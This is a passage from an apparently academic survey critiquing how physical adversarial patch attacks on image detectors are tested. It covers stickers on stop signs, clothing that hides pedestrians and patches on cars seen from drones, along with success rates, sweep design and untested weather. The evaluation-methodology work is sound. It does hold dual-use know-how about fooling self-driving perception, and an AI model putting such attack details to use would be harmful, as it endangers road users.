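The clothes might still hide someone from a car. In a simulation with the camera 10 m away, the pattern succeeded almost every time at elevations from 0° to 60°. Its success rate fell to about 57% between 80° and 90°, where the head and shoulders hide the chest. But none of the real photographs were taken at a car's height, so they can't confirm the simulated result for a car.

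The choice of views can also change which pattern seems most effective. *AdvReal* and Huang and colleagues both ran simulated tests of older patterns against YOLO v2. *AdvReal* placed the simulated person 1 to 4 m from the camera, against street scenes photographed from a car, while Huang and colleagues used scenes from roadside cameras. NatPatch, an older patch made to look natural, succeeded in 6% of images in the street scenes and 69% in the roadside scenes. The AdvReal pattern succeeded in 89% of images in the street scenes but only 54% in the roadside scenes.

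Part of the difference between the two tests comes from the detector. With a plain white patch, YOLO v2 missed the person in 1% of the street images and 17% of the roadside ones. Subtracting those rates leaves NatPatch with a gain of 5 points on the street images and 52 on the roadside ones, and AdvReal with gains of 88 and 37. The two simulations also differ in their backgrounds and rendering, so the viewpoints can't explain the whole difference. In both papers, the researchers' own pattern performed best under the conditions they had chosen.

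### Ranges taken from the optimisation

*AdvReal* is about self-driving cars, but its physical test covers only 2 to 4 m, and a car at 30 mph travels 4 m in 0.3 seconds. The test distances seem to follow from how the researchers optimised the pattern, which they did by simulating the camera at 1 to 4 m.

Testing inside that range is a fair check on whether the pattern survived printing, folding and real light, but it shows little about the full range of conditions in which the pattern works. The paper concludes that distance has little effect on its patterns. That holds in good light, where success rates were between 81% and 100% at every distance. In poor light, the version optimised against YOLO v2 succeeded in 94% of photographs at 3 m and 34% at 4 m.

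That drop occurs at the last distance in both the test and the optimisation. It could mark the limit of the pattern's working range, or it could be specific to that pattern in that light, since the version made against YOLOv3 improved with distance in the same conditions. A few photographs at 5 and 6 m would help to settle it.

Some of the older patterns clearly reached their limit within the same 2 to 4 m range. In good light, NatPatch fell from 65% at 2 m to 14% at 3 m and 0% at 4 m. Researchers can therefore find one pattern's limit with a range that shows them almost nothing about the limits of another.

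### Ranges borrowed from earlier papers

Reusing an earlier paper's positions makes the results easier to compare. Chen and colleagues and the *GRAPHITE* researchers both reused the 2017 stop-sign positions. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* takes its physical set-up from the group's previous work.

But the original reason for the positions may not apply to the new object. The 2017 distances suited a 30-inch stop sign. A 24 cm patch at the same 40 feet would take up as many pixels as the stop sign at about 127 feet. To keep the two tests comparable, the researcher would have to match the sizes in pixels, which means moving the patch to about 13 feet.

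When researchers borrow distances from earlier work, readers may also miss that no one has given a reason for them. *The Outline of Deception* and the study of worn patches both use 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, and Lu and colleagues photographed A4 signs at 0.5 and 1.5 m in 2017. Neither later paper cites the earlier test as its reason, so the overlap may be a coincidence or a preference for round numbers. The tests differ despite the shared distances, because an A4 sign at 1.5 m represents a real sign at 5.4 m, while a worn patch at 1.5 m represents a patch at that distance.

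### Limits of the room and the print

The size of the room is a good reason to test a full-size object only at short range. Bagley and colleagues could hardly have tested beyond 9 m in a laboratory of ordinary length. Room size is a weak reason when the object is small, because a 1:24 model car just over 2 m away can imitate a real car at 50 m, and an A4 sign 3.4 m away can imitate the farthest of the 2017 positions.

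Researchers sometimes test only short distances even when they have room for longer ones. In the study of patches worn by volunteers, the volunteers also walked through offices and corridors with the patches on, so the researchers had room to measure success beyond 1.5 m.

Other equipment can limit a test more than the room does. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* projects a real photograph onto a whiteboard and places a small printed model car where the vehicle was. The model has to line up with the photograph's viewpoint. Moving the camera to the side changes the view of the model, but the scene behind it stays flat. The number of useful views therefore depends on the photographs in the data set, and the researchers took too few views to calculate a reliable average precision.

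### Ranges with no stated reason

Zheng and colleagues carefully explain why they chose their equipment, but not why they chose their range. Earlier researchers had asked people to turn their heads, which is hard to repeat exactly. Zheng and colleagues instead had each person sit still while the camera moved along a cross-shaped rail 50 cm away, so the movement was the same for every sticker.

The camera also moved very little. At 50 cm, 5° to the side is 4.4 cm, and 2° up or down is 1.7 cm. At 5°, the sticker looks only 0.4% narrower. The researchers count about 35 poses per video, compared with 8 in an earlier study, but all 35 come from a cross less than 9 cm wide. This tests whether the attack survives small camera movements, but not whether it survives a glance to one side. The same rail could have reached 30° if the arms of the cross had been 29 cm long.

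D'Urso and colleagues don't explain their choice of five distances either, but it is a good one. The distances are closer together near the sign, where its size in the picture changes fastest. At the other four distances, the sign's width in the picture is 79%, 67%, 50% and 33% of its width at 0.30 m, so the steps in size are fairly even. With five equally spaced distances over the same range, the first step would have been from 100% to 67%.

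The researchers also tested beyond the distance at which the patches stop working. They optimised three patches to look like pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. At 0.30 m, the large versions lowered the detector's confidence in the stop sign by 0.32 to 0.36, from 0.78 on the clean sign. The drop was 0.04 to 0.15 at 0.45 m and about 0.01 at 0.90 m. At 0.60 m, a plain black square lowered confidence by 0.15, more than any of the three patches. If the test had stopped at 0.38 m, where the large patches still lowered confidence by about 0.30, the patches would have looked effective at every distance tested.

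### Ranges set by the detector

Cheng and colleagues ended their first sweep at 41 m because, they said, detectors begin to miss people who aren't wearing a patch beyond that distance. Anyone can repeat the measurement behind this claim, and the team's own later test with unpatched people confirmed it.

The maximum distance at which a detector reliably finds people without an attack depends on the detector, the camera and the lighting. Huang and colleagues found that poor light shortened this distance by 2 to 5 m for people in ordinary clothes. Tests that use the same maximum distance in good and poor light can therefore include positions in poor light where the detector doesn't reliably find people even without the attack.

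## How much can a thin or uneven set of positions inflate reported robustness?

Researchers photograph only a few positions within their chosen range and seldom space them evenly. In the 2017 stop-sign sweep, Eykholt and colleagues took seven of their 15 photographs from straight in front of the sign and one from 60° to the side. For one of their signs, the same 15 results can give a success rate of 42% or 84%, depending on the weight given to each position.

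### The success rate is a weighted average

If r_c is the success rate in cell c, any headline rate R for a sweep has the form:

R = Σ w_c × r_c

Here w_c is the weight of cell c, and the weights add up to 1. A pooled success rate counts every photograph equally, so w_c is the number of photographs in the cell divided by the total number in the sweep. Researchers therefore set the weights, often without realizing it, when they decide where to put the camera and how many pictures to take. A cell that nobody photographed has a weight of zero.

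Suppose a pattern always works at 5 m and never at 20 m. Thirty photographs at 5 m and ten at 20 m give a success rate of 75%, while ten at 5 m and thirty at 20 m give 25%. By changing the share of photographs taken at each position, a tester can get any overall rate between the rates at the worst and best positions. These shares affect the result unless the pattern works equally well at every position.

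Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*, write the weights into the definition of their measure. They use an image generator to design printed patches that make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. Their "angle-aware" success rate is:

∫ w(θ) × ASR(θ) dθ

ASR(θ) is the attack success rate at viewing angle θ, and the weights w(θ) again add up to 1. A tester can choose w to suit a particular use.

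The tester still has to decide where the formula's range ends. Ji and colleagues tested their patches beside a road from one distance and 15 angles between −70° and 70°. Their best method had an average success rate of 65.9% across the angles and five detectors. A flat sheet would appear edge-on at ±90° and at only 17% of its width at ±80°. If the attack failed at those four angles, adding them would lower the rate to about 52%. Their digital test covers the whole half-circle, and the same method averages 32.5% there. The wider range probably explains part of the gap.

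A cell also gets zero weight if researchers test it but don't report it. Bagley and colleagues tried their patches in the laboratory on detectors they had not designed them for, but the results "were not good enough to be reported". Their physical figures therefore cover only the detector they optimised against. In digital tests, their best patch lowered that detector's average precision to 16%, but Faster R-CNN's only to 71%. Bagley and colleagues disclosed the omission, but other researchers may leave out weak results without saying so.

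### One sweep, three success rates

The graffiti stickers from the 2017 sweep show how much the weights can matter. In the table, "yes" means LISA-CNN gave the altered stop sign the target label, Speed Limit 45, and a dash means there was no photograph.

| Distance | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 10 ft | yes | yes | no | – | – |
| 15 ft | yes | yes | – | – | – |
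| 20 ft | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| 25 ft | yes | – | – | – | – |
| 30 ft | yes | – | – | – | – |
| 40 ft | yes | – | – | – | – |

Ten successes in 15 photographs give a success rate of 67%. The head-on photographs account for 47% of the weight in that average, and the one photograph from 60° accounts for 7%.

Counting every angle equally gives an average of 42%, from rates of 86% at 0°, 75% at 15°, 50% at 30°, and 0% at 45° and 60°. Counting every distance equally gives an average of 84%, from rates of 20% at 5 feet, 67% at 10 feet and 100% at the other five distances.

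The averages differ so much because the sweep didn't vary angle and distance independently. The only photographs from 45° and 60° were taken at 5 feet, where the stickers failed even from the front. Averaging the columns counts the failures at 45° and 60° as evidence about wide angles in general, though the short distance may have caused them. Averaging the rows gives a perfect score to five distances where nobody tested an angle above 15°.

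Seven distances and five angles make 35 combinations, and Eykholt and colleagues photographed 15 of them. If the stickers failed in all 20 missing cells, the rate over the full grid would be 10 out of 35, or 29%. If they worked in all 20, it would be 30 out of 35, or 86%. The gap between these bounds is 57 percentage points, which is simply the share of cells with no photograph. The same calculation works for the other signs:

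| Altered sign | Reported rate | Angles weighted equally | Distances weighted equally | Possible range over all 35 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN | 67% | 42% | 84% | 29–86% |
| Right Turn, arrow only, LISA-CNN | 73% | 62% | 75% | 31–89% |
| Stop, art stickers, GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 70% | 85% | 34–91% |
| Stop, art stickers, LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43–100% |

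The bounds are wide because they assume nothing about the missing cells. Stickers that work at 20 feet and 15° will probably also work at 25 feet and 15°, so the lowest figures are unlikely. But that is a judgement about how classifiers behave, which the photographs can't confirm.

The full grid isn't the right standard for every use. The viewing angle changes even as a car approaches a sign beside a straight road, although Eykholt and colleagues expected it to change mainly when a car turns, changes lanes or follows a bend. If a car's camera passes 3 m to the side of a sign that faces straight down the road, it sees the sign at about 14° from 40 feet away, 19° from 30 feet, 30° from 20 feet and 41° from 15 feet. The sweep has no photograph close to any of these positions. Five of its photographs were taken from 5 feet, where four of the five graffiti failures occurred, but this camera never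 gets closer than about 10 feet.

Wang and colleagues worked out how often a car's camera would record each size of sign. A sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, and a camera moving at constant speed records the same number of frames in every metre. The number of frames for each pixel of sign width is therefore proportional to 1/s², so most frames show a small sign. In the 2017 sweep, eight of the 15 positions (53%) are within 10 feet of the sign, but a camera moving from 40 feet to 5 feet at constant speed would record only 14% of its frames within 10 feet.

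### Why the gaps cannot be filled by guessing

A tester might hope to infer the result at an untested position from the results at neighbouring ones, for example by expecting a pattern that works at 0° and 30° to work at 15° too.

The art stickers that had an 80% success rate on GTSRB-CNN are a counterexample. At 10 feet, the classifier gave the target label, Speed Limit 80, with 98% confidence from 0° and 77% confidence from 30°, but from 15° it classified the sign as Stop with 75% confidence. The other two failures also lie between successes. From 15°, the stickers worked at 5 and 20 feet but failed at 10 and 15 feet, and at 15 feet the classifier was 90% confident in Stop. At 5 feet, they worked from 30° and 60° but not from 45°. If Eykholt and colleagues had skipped these three positions, they would have reported a 100% success rate.

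The attack failed clearly each time, with the classifier at least 75% confident in an answer the attacker did not want. But with one photograph per position, nobody can tell whether the stickers stop working there or whether that picture was odd in some way, such as its crop.

Wang and colleagues give a clearer case, from a simulated approach to a stop sign. They optimised a pattern for signs between 30 and 416 pixels wide and measured how often YOLO v2 missed the sign:

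| Distance | 4–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign missed | 98.6% | 6.1% | 0% | 1.0% | 58.5% | 99.1% | 100% |

The pattern hardly works at all between 5 and 20 m, but photographs taken only at 4.5 m and 27 m would suggest that it works about 99% of the time over the whole approach. Some of the success at long range may be due to the detector itself, because in the road videos YOLO v2 never detected even a clean sign beyond 20 m.

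Similarly, in laboratory sweeps by Bagley and colleagues, a patch's strength sometimes spiked at one distance. A smooth line between two measured distances would miss any spike or dip between them.

### A denser sweep of seven objects

The best evidence on how much success varies within one sweep comes from *AdvScene*, for which Yuan and Zhang photographed seven patched objects: the three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They made a targeted patch for each object, took about 305 photographs of each on average, and tested the patches on a Vision Transformer, a common type of image classifier.

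Since nobody can photograph every position, Yuan and Zhang also built a 3D copy of each scene from photographs of the clean object taken from many sides. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs and adjusts them until pictures rendered from them match the photographs. Yuan and Zhang then chose one view, which they call the anchor view, and optimised a patch for it with ordinary methods.

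The method then puts the patch into the 3D scene by recolouring the blobs on the object's surface and adding new ones for fine detail. Many 3D arrangements look right only from the anchor view, such as a patch that floats in front of the sign. To prevent this, the method keeps the new blobs close to the surface and penalises any change outside the patch, including in clean views from other sides. A computer can then render the patched object from any position.

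To check the copy, they printed the same patches, stuck them on the real objects and took photographs. They estimated the camera position for each photograph and rendered the 3D scene from there. They also tested a flat overlay, which takes less work. Software warps the patch to fit the view and pastes it onto a picture of the clean scene. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

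| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | 3D copy | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
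| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The pooled rate for the real photographs is 45.26%, but the rates in individual bins range from 0.19% to 66.89%. A sweep limited to nearly head-on views within 3 m would have given a little over 60%, and one that began at 3 m less than 25%. Weighting the eight bins equally gives 39%.

At more than 45°, the patches almost never worked within 1 m and worked best of all between 1 and 3 m. Distance might have a real effect, but the photographs in the two bins may also be mostly of different objects. The table doesn't give the number of photographs per bin, so a reader can't check.

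At close, steep angles, the flat overlay predicted a 59.85% success rate, but real patches achieved only 0.19%. Yuan and Zhang attribute this gap to the fact that an overlay can keep the patch looking as it does from the front, while a real patch at that angle looks squeezed and is hard to see. Sweeps that use overlays instead of photographs can therefore overstate success at their widest angles.

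The 3D copy got that bin right but overestimated success beyond 3 m, predicting 42% where the real rate was 25%, and 35% where it was 20%. The object takes up few pixels at that range, so small errors in the copy or in the estimated camera position matter more. Yuan and Zhang therefore base their later conclusions on near and medium distances.

The copy's reported 99.30% agreement is 100% minus the difference between 45.96% and 45.26%. This figure is pooled across the eight bins, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The copy was 4 points too low close up and head-on, and 17 points too high head-on beyond 3 m. Agreement within the bins averages 93.7%, and only one bin reaches 99.30%. The overlay's pooled figure of 93.54% is even more misleading, because its agreement averages 81.0% over the bins and is only 40% in the worst one. The copy is clearly the better method on either calculation.

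### Testing the views the pattern was made for

Yuan and Zhang then used 3D copies of 59 other scenes to test how far from the anchor view the attack still succeeds. They varied nine camera properties, such as distance, height and direction, using 91 values for each and three noisy versions of every picture, for a total of 2,457 pictures per scene. Targeted success was highest near the anchor view and fell sharply away from it for most of the nine properties.

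Most papers optimise a pattern for a set of views and then test it in or near the same set. If success clusters around the design view, such a test mostly samples the views where the pattern is strongest. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, measured the size of this effect in simulation. They inserted flat patches into photographs to make a classifier output one of 15 chosen labels, which they grouped as five easy to induce, five of medium difficulty and five hard.

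When they optimised patches at a single roll angle, meaning that the patch never turned like a wheel, the patches for the easy and medium labels succeeded almost 100% of the time at that angle. The success rate fell away as soon as the patch turned at all. Averaged over a full turn, the results were:

| Roll angles used in the optimisation | Easy labels | Medium labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
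| 0° only | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Up to 45° either way | 49% | 35% | 4% |
| Up to 90° either way | 65% | 50% | 2% |
| Full turn | 81% | 49% | 2% |

A test at the design angle alone would give a success rate of nearly 100% for a patch that averages 8% over a full rotation. The low average hardly matters for a road sign, because road signs are mounted upright, but it would matter for a sticker on something that people pick up and put down in different orientations.

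Yuan and Zhang found that roll had a weaker effect than most other camera changes. The two results probably don't conflict, because Yuan and Zhang by default optimised their patches with rotations of up to 20° either way, which gave the patches some tolerance to roll. When they left out all simulated changes of view, the patches almost never worked away from the anchor view. Stronger simulated changes widened the area where the patches worked, up to a point. Nearly all the benefit came from geometric changes, and simulated blur and camera noise on their own did almost nothing.

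Ji and colleagues found the same clustering when they optimised a patch's pixels directly. The patch did well at the angles used in the optimisation and poorly at others. Their main method also used only nine angles for optimisation, but ten of the 15 angles in their road test were not among those nine. That is a fairer check than reusing the optimisation angles, although all 15 lie within the ±75° range used for optimisation.

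### Stopping before the pattern fails

If a sweep ends while the pattern still works, the reported success rate covers only the part of the range where the pattern does well. *DOEPatch* (2023), a paper on patches against object detectors, tested each patch with 100 photographs at each of three ranges, 2 to 4 m, 5 to 7 m and 8 to 10 m. The patches worked less well at 5 to 7 m, and all of them failed at 8 to 10 m. A test that stopped at 4 m, as some tests of patterned clothing do, would have missed this decline.

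Suppose a patch succeeds in 90% of photographs at short range, 45% at medium range and none at long range. Its pooled success rate is 90% if the sweep stops at 4 m, 68% if it stops at 7 m and 45% if it stops at 10 m. Adding three more ranges at which the patch fails lowers the rate to 23%. The pooled rate therefore depends on which distances the tester includes, but the distance at which the patch stops working is the same in every sweep that reaches it.

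Viewing angle has a similar limit. In Lennon and colleagues' simulations, success dropped steeply once the patch turned about 60° away from the camera, and by 70° it was zero in almost every case, even when they had optimised the patch for angles up to 60°. With that optimisation, patches for easy labels averaged 52% success over a range of 180°. If success is zero beyond 70°, the same patches would average about 67% in a test that stopped at 70°.

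A sweep can also stop too early to show whether the pattern has failed. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the undefended detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved out to 9 m, the longest distance tested. The patches were clearly weakening, but knowing whether they still had any effect at 9 m requires the detector's score on the same scene with no patch.

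### Counting misses that would have happened anyway

A sweep that extends too far has the opposite problem, because detectors miss ordinary objects at long range and a plain count includes those misses as attack successes. Attack gain corrects for this by subtracting the failure rate on the clean object. Yuan and Zhang calculate it separately for each bin of conditions, both for disappearance attacks and for attacks where any wrong label counts as success. For targeted attacks they report the plain success rate, since detectors seldom give a clean object the attacker's chosen label.

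Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero took 500 frames of a vase in each of 20 conditions. YOLO v2 missed the vase in 76% of frames with their strongest patch and in 22% with no patch, so the patch raised the miss rate by 54 points. A plain white square raised it by 24 points, which suggests that simply covering part of the view accounts for a large share of the strongest patch's effect.

The gain for Wang and colleagues' stop-sign pattern, which has a 71.2% miss rate, is only about 5 points. Weighting every metre equally lowers it to about 1 point, because the 1 m band from 4 to 5 m then no longer counts as much as the 5 m bands.

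Wang and colleagues also report a miss rate of 33.1% at the distances that matter for braking. This equals the average of the three bands from 5 to 20 m, where the clean sign averages 32.5%. When they redesigned the pattern for those distances, the overall miss rate rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%, but the rate in the braking range rose from 33.1% to 84.6%. The simulated car, which had always stopped at 25 mph, now ran the sign in all ten trials.

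Attack gain can't be above zero at positions where the detector always misses the clean object, so averaging over many such positions makes a pattern look weaker than it is. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero acknowledge that their score can't distinguish an ineffective patch from a detector that does badly even without one. The gain of Wang and colleagues' original pattern rises from 5 points to 11 if we count only the four distance bands where YOLO v2 sometimes found the clean stop sign.

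### When a thin grid understates robustness

A sparse set of positions can also miss those where a pattern works best. Lu and colleagues photographed their printed signs from only 0.5 m and 1.5 m, so a pattern that worked best at 1 m could have looked weak at both distances.

Cheng and colleagues designed a patch to hide people at all distances and measured an average success rate of 74% between 5 and 38 m. If they had tested it only in a room 9 m long, the rate would have been about 40%.

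Giving too much weight to positions that rarely occur also inflates reported robustness. Four of the five positions where the graffiti stickers failed were at 5 feet, closer than a passing car would usually come. In the comparison of patch defences, the defended detectors did worst when the camera was within 30° of head-on, with average precision 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The test ran from −90° to 90°, so an even spread would give those central angles only a third of the weight. A camera at the end of a corridor sees most people from the front, so an average over the half-circle would understate the attack there.

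### Why more photographs at the same positions do not help

Repeated photographs show how reliable the result is in one cell. If a patch succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials, its true success rate under those exact conditions is very likely above 80%, which a single photograph can't establish. Repeats would have shown whether the art stickers really fail at 10 feet and 15°. But they give no information about untested cells, so they can't narrow the 29–86% range for the graffiti stickers.

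*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* concludes that its patch is robust to changes in distance, but its tests cover only a one-metre range, ending 1.5 m from the camera. The 20 trials per cell give solid figures for the nine cells within that range.

Photographs taken from the same position also tend to give the same result. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero tested three adversarial patches in 20 conditions each, and in 54 of the 60 combinations, at least 90% of the 500 frames had the same outcome. Frames after the first few therefore usually add little information.

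Statisticians have a formula for this:

effective number of photographs = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of photographs, n is the number at each position, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes at one position are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For the strongest of the three patches, ρ is about 0.79, calculated from the counts. Its 10,000 frames therefore give about as much information as 25 independent photographs, only slightly more than the 20 conditions. Taking 5,000 frames per condition would leave this effective sample size at about 25, while doubling the number of conditions would double it. The formula treats the 20 conditions as a random sample, which they weren't, so 25 may be too high.

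Testing too few objects and places can also inflate reported robustness. Yuan and Zhang optimised patches in one reconstructed scene and moved them to other scenes with the same kind of object, for example from one book to another. Targeted success fell almost to the level without a patch. Their seven physical scenes have over 2,000 photographs in total, but 305 photographs of one stop sign are mainly evidence about that patch on that sign in that place.

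## Which conditions are usually left out?

Sweeps usually leave out weather, which researchers can't control, and old or dirty prints, because researchers rarely wait for a print to age. Many also use only one background and one or two people. Most sweeps do vary distance, angle and, indoors, lighting, which researchers can set.

### How each condition could change the result

Falling rain blurs the view, and a drop on the lens distorts part of the picture. Water that soaks into matte paper darkens the colours, while water on a laminated print forms a shiny film. The film reflects about 2% of the light that hits it head-on, 6% at 60° and 35% at 80°, so a wet sign can have much more glare at wide angles. Some inks run, and wet paper buckles.

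Fog replaces part of the light from an object with scattered daylight, and conditions described as "foggy" can remove a little of a pattern's contrast or nearly all of it. In the haze formula that Cheng and colleagues used, the fraction of contrast left at distance d is e^(−βd). If visibility means the distance at which 2% of the contrast is left, β is about 3.9 divided by the visibility. Weather services call it fog when visibility is under 1 km. A sign 40 m away keeps 86% of its contrast when visibility is 1 km and 4% when it is 50 m.

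Snow can cover the pattern. It also brightens the scene, so a camera with automatic exposure may record the object as too dark.

When the sun is low behind a sign, the sign's face gets only light from the sky and the ground. The camera may expose for the bright sky and leave the pattern dark and noisy. A low sun behind the camera lights the sign with strong, orange light and may cause glare.

At dusk, cameras need longer exposures, which blur anything that moves across the picture. Suppose a car drives at 30 mph along a path 3 m to the side of a stop sign, with the 1,920-pixel camera from the earlier examples. When the car is 10 m from the sign, the sign shifts by about 23 pixels during a 1/30-second exposure, nearly a fifth of its width. During a daytime exposure of 1/1,000 second, it shifts by less than one pixel. Pictures taken from a tripod don't have this blur, even at dusk.

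Headlights cause another problem for stickers. Most road signs have a retroreflective face, which sends light back towards its source, while ordinary paper scatters light in all directions. At night, a white paper sticker would probably look dark against the bright sign, so the black and white strips from the 2017 attack could look like one dark shape.

Prints also age. Dust covers every colour with a thin brown layer, and sunlight bleaches some inks faster than others, so colours shift as well as fade. When a sheet curls, its parts face different ways, so some look squeezed to the camera and others fall in shadow.

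The background matters because a detector also uses what surrounds an object. Lu, Sibai and Fabry's extreme stop sign fooled Faster R-CNN far more often in front of trees than against the sky.

A wearer's size changes how much of the person a patch covers. A 24 cm patch spans 16% of the height of someone 1.5 m tall and 13% of the height of someone 1.9 m tall. Posture and the fit of the clothes change where the patch sits and how it folds.

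### How many recent papers test them

Eight papers published between August 2025 and August 2026 give a rough idea of current practice. Three are about road signs, other objects or driving scenes: *The Outline of Deception*, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) and a paper by Yuan and Zhang. The other five are about hiding people: *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), and papers by Bagley and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues.

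The table counts a paper only if its main physical test compares results for the condition with a real camera and a real object.

| Condition | Papers that compare it |
|---|---|
| Rain or wet surfaces | 0 of 8 |
| Fog or haze | 1 of 8 |
| Snow | 0 of 8 |
| Low sun or backlight | 0 of 8 |
| Dusk, night or headlights | 0 of 8 |
| Dirt, fading or curling | 0 of 8 |
| Background | 1 of 8 |
| The person wearing or holding the object | 1 of the 5 about hiding people |

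The sample is small and not random, and a paper's appendix might include more tests. Some papers come close to a comparison. Huang and colleagues compared good and poor light outside the simulator, and rain, fog and night inside it. Yuan and Zhang photographed seven real scenes, but each had a different object, so their results can't separate the effect of the background from that of the object. The driving paper reports high success despite "complex environmental variations" but doesn't name them.

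Only the thermal study, which used clothing made to hide people from infrared cameras, compares fog with other weather. The researchers took 1,200 images of volunteers in each kind of weather. The clothing succeeded in 78% of images in sunshine, 76% under cloud and 75% in fog. They attribute the similar results to their optimisation, which simulated noise, temperature changes and different backgrounds, and to thermal cameras' ability to see through fog. The second reason doesn't apply to ordinary cameras, so the result is a poor guide to how well printed patterns would work against them in fog.

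Differences between people are usually left out. Bagley and colleagues are the exception, reporting separate results for each of their six celebrity cut-outs. The cut-outs differ in shape and clothing, but they don't walk or change posture as real people do.

Some older papers include tests in natural light. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes patches on one car designed to fool another car's camera. The researchers optimised the patches indoors, then tried them outdoors at different times of day. The patches still worked, though less well in very harsh light.

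### Patches in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the most striking failure in difficult outdoor conditions, from a test in the Mojave Desert. The researchers, mostly at RAND, a US research organisation, attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of which they had trained further on pictures taken from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone.

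The patches worked well when the researchers inserted them into images with software. On the version trained on drone pictures, the larger patch cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71.

Hartnett and colleagues printed patches on several sizes of paper and on fabric. They fixed some to a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. A hired photographer filmed 22 videos by drone, mostly from 400 feet. Bright sun caused glare on the Jeep, its wheels threw up dust, and trees partly hid it. The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

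The researchers checked whether they had made a mistake. Printed patches caused false detections in close-up phone photographs, but not in a phone photograph of patches on the Jeep. Patches inserted into the desert pictures by software also worked. This makes a simple error in the patches unlikely, and the researchers concluded that the difficulty lay in moving from software to the real world.

The researchers mainly suspected scale rather than the weather. One set of patches was 160 pixels wide and made for satellite images at 30 cm per pixel, so each patch represented a square 48 m across. The printed sheet was 1.2 m across, about 40 times smaller. In one software test, changing the size of the patch or the background by only about 10% removed the effect. Distance added to the problem, because with a 60° lens and 1,920-pixel frames, a 1.2 m sheet seen from 400 feet is about 17 pixels wide,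 roughly a tenth of the width the patch was optimised for.

Hartnett and colleagues list several other limits:

- They tried only one kind of attack and a narrow range of print materials.
- They used Expectation over Transformation for only one patch, with random changes of size, and it did no better.
- The models had cheap training on data that only loosely matched the desert.
- They judged some results by eye and did not explore the conditions systematically.

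They suspect that patches that work in a wide range of real conditions would be very hard to make, even with far greater resources, though they don't claim it is impossible to fool a detector from above with a patch.

The test is good evidence that an attack that works in software can fail outdoors, but weak evidence about the effects of glare and dust, because the researchers had no matching videos shot in soft light and still air. The attack would probably have failed on a calm, cloudy day too, because the patches were so small in the picture.

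### Cars seen from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) at the University of Adelaide had more success from closer range. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* describes the patches they made to hide parked and moving cars from a version of YOLOv3. One kind was a sheet on the car's roof, and the other was three strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m.

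The detector's objectness score is its estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object. The table shows how much lower the average score was for a car with a patch than for the same car without one.

| Place | Car | Patch | Parked in sun | Parked in shade | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | Roof | 74.9% | 74.5% | 65.7% |
| Side street | White | Roof | 71.5% | 80.3% | 71.4% |
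| Side street | Grey | Ground | 57.1% | – | – |
| Side street | White | Ground | 25.2% | – | – |
| Car park | Grey | Roof | 49.1% | – | – |
| Car park | White | Roof | 25.4% | – | – |
| Car park | Blue | Roof | – | 79.2% | – |

Du and colleagues report score reductions of 25% to 85%, depending on the car and the surroundings, though the largest average in their table is about 80%. In the sun, the white car with a roof patch lost 71.5% of its score in the street but only 25.4% in the car park. The surroundings may explain only part of that difference, because the researchers had optimised a separate patch for each place and the camera was higher above the car park.

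Untested combinations limit conclusions about light. In the car park, Du and colleagues tested only three of the 12 possible combinations of three cars, sun or shade, and parked or moving. They tested the blue car only in the shade and the other two only in the sun, so the blue car's high figure could come from its colour or from the shade. On the street, where they tested both kinds of light, the grey car's figure was the same in sun and shade, while the white car's differed by about 9 points.

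Some of the drop in score also comes from covering part of the car. In the software tests, random patterns lowered the score by 22% to 51%, but the physical tests compared an adversarial patch only with no patch.

Du and colleagues also added simulated sun, rain, fog, snow and autumn leaves to the images during optimisation to prepare the patches for bad weather, but this did not help. On the side street, roof patches made without weather effects lowered the score by 71% in normal test images and by 62% in images with simulated weather. Patches made with weather effects lowered it by 60% and 56% respectively.

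Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the experiment in software with the same kind of detector and reached the same conclusion. They suggest that fog, rain and snow favour different changes to the pattern during optimisation, which leaves it weaker overall.

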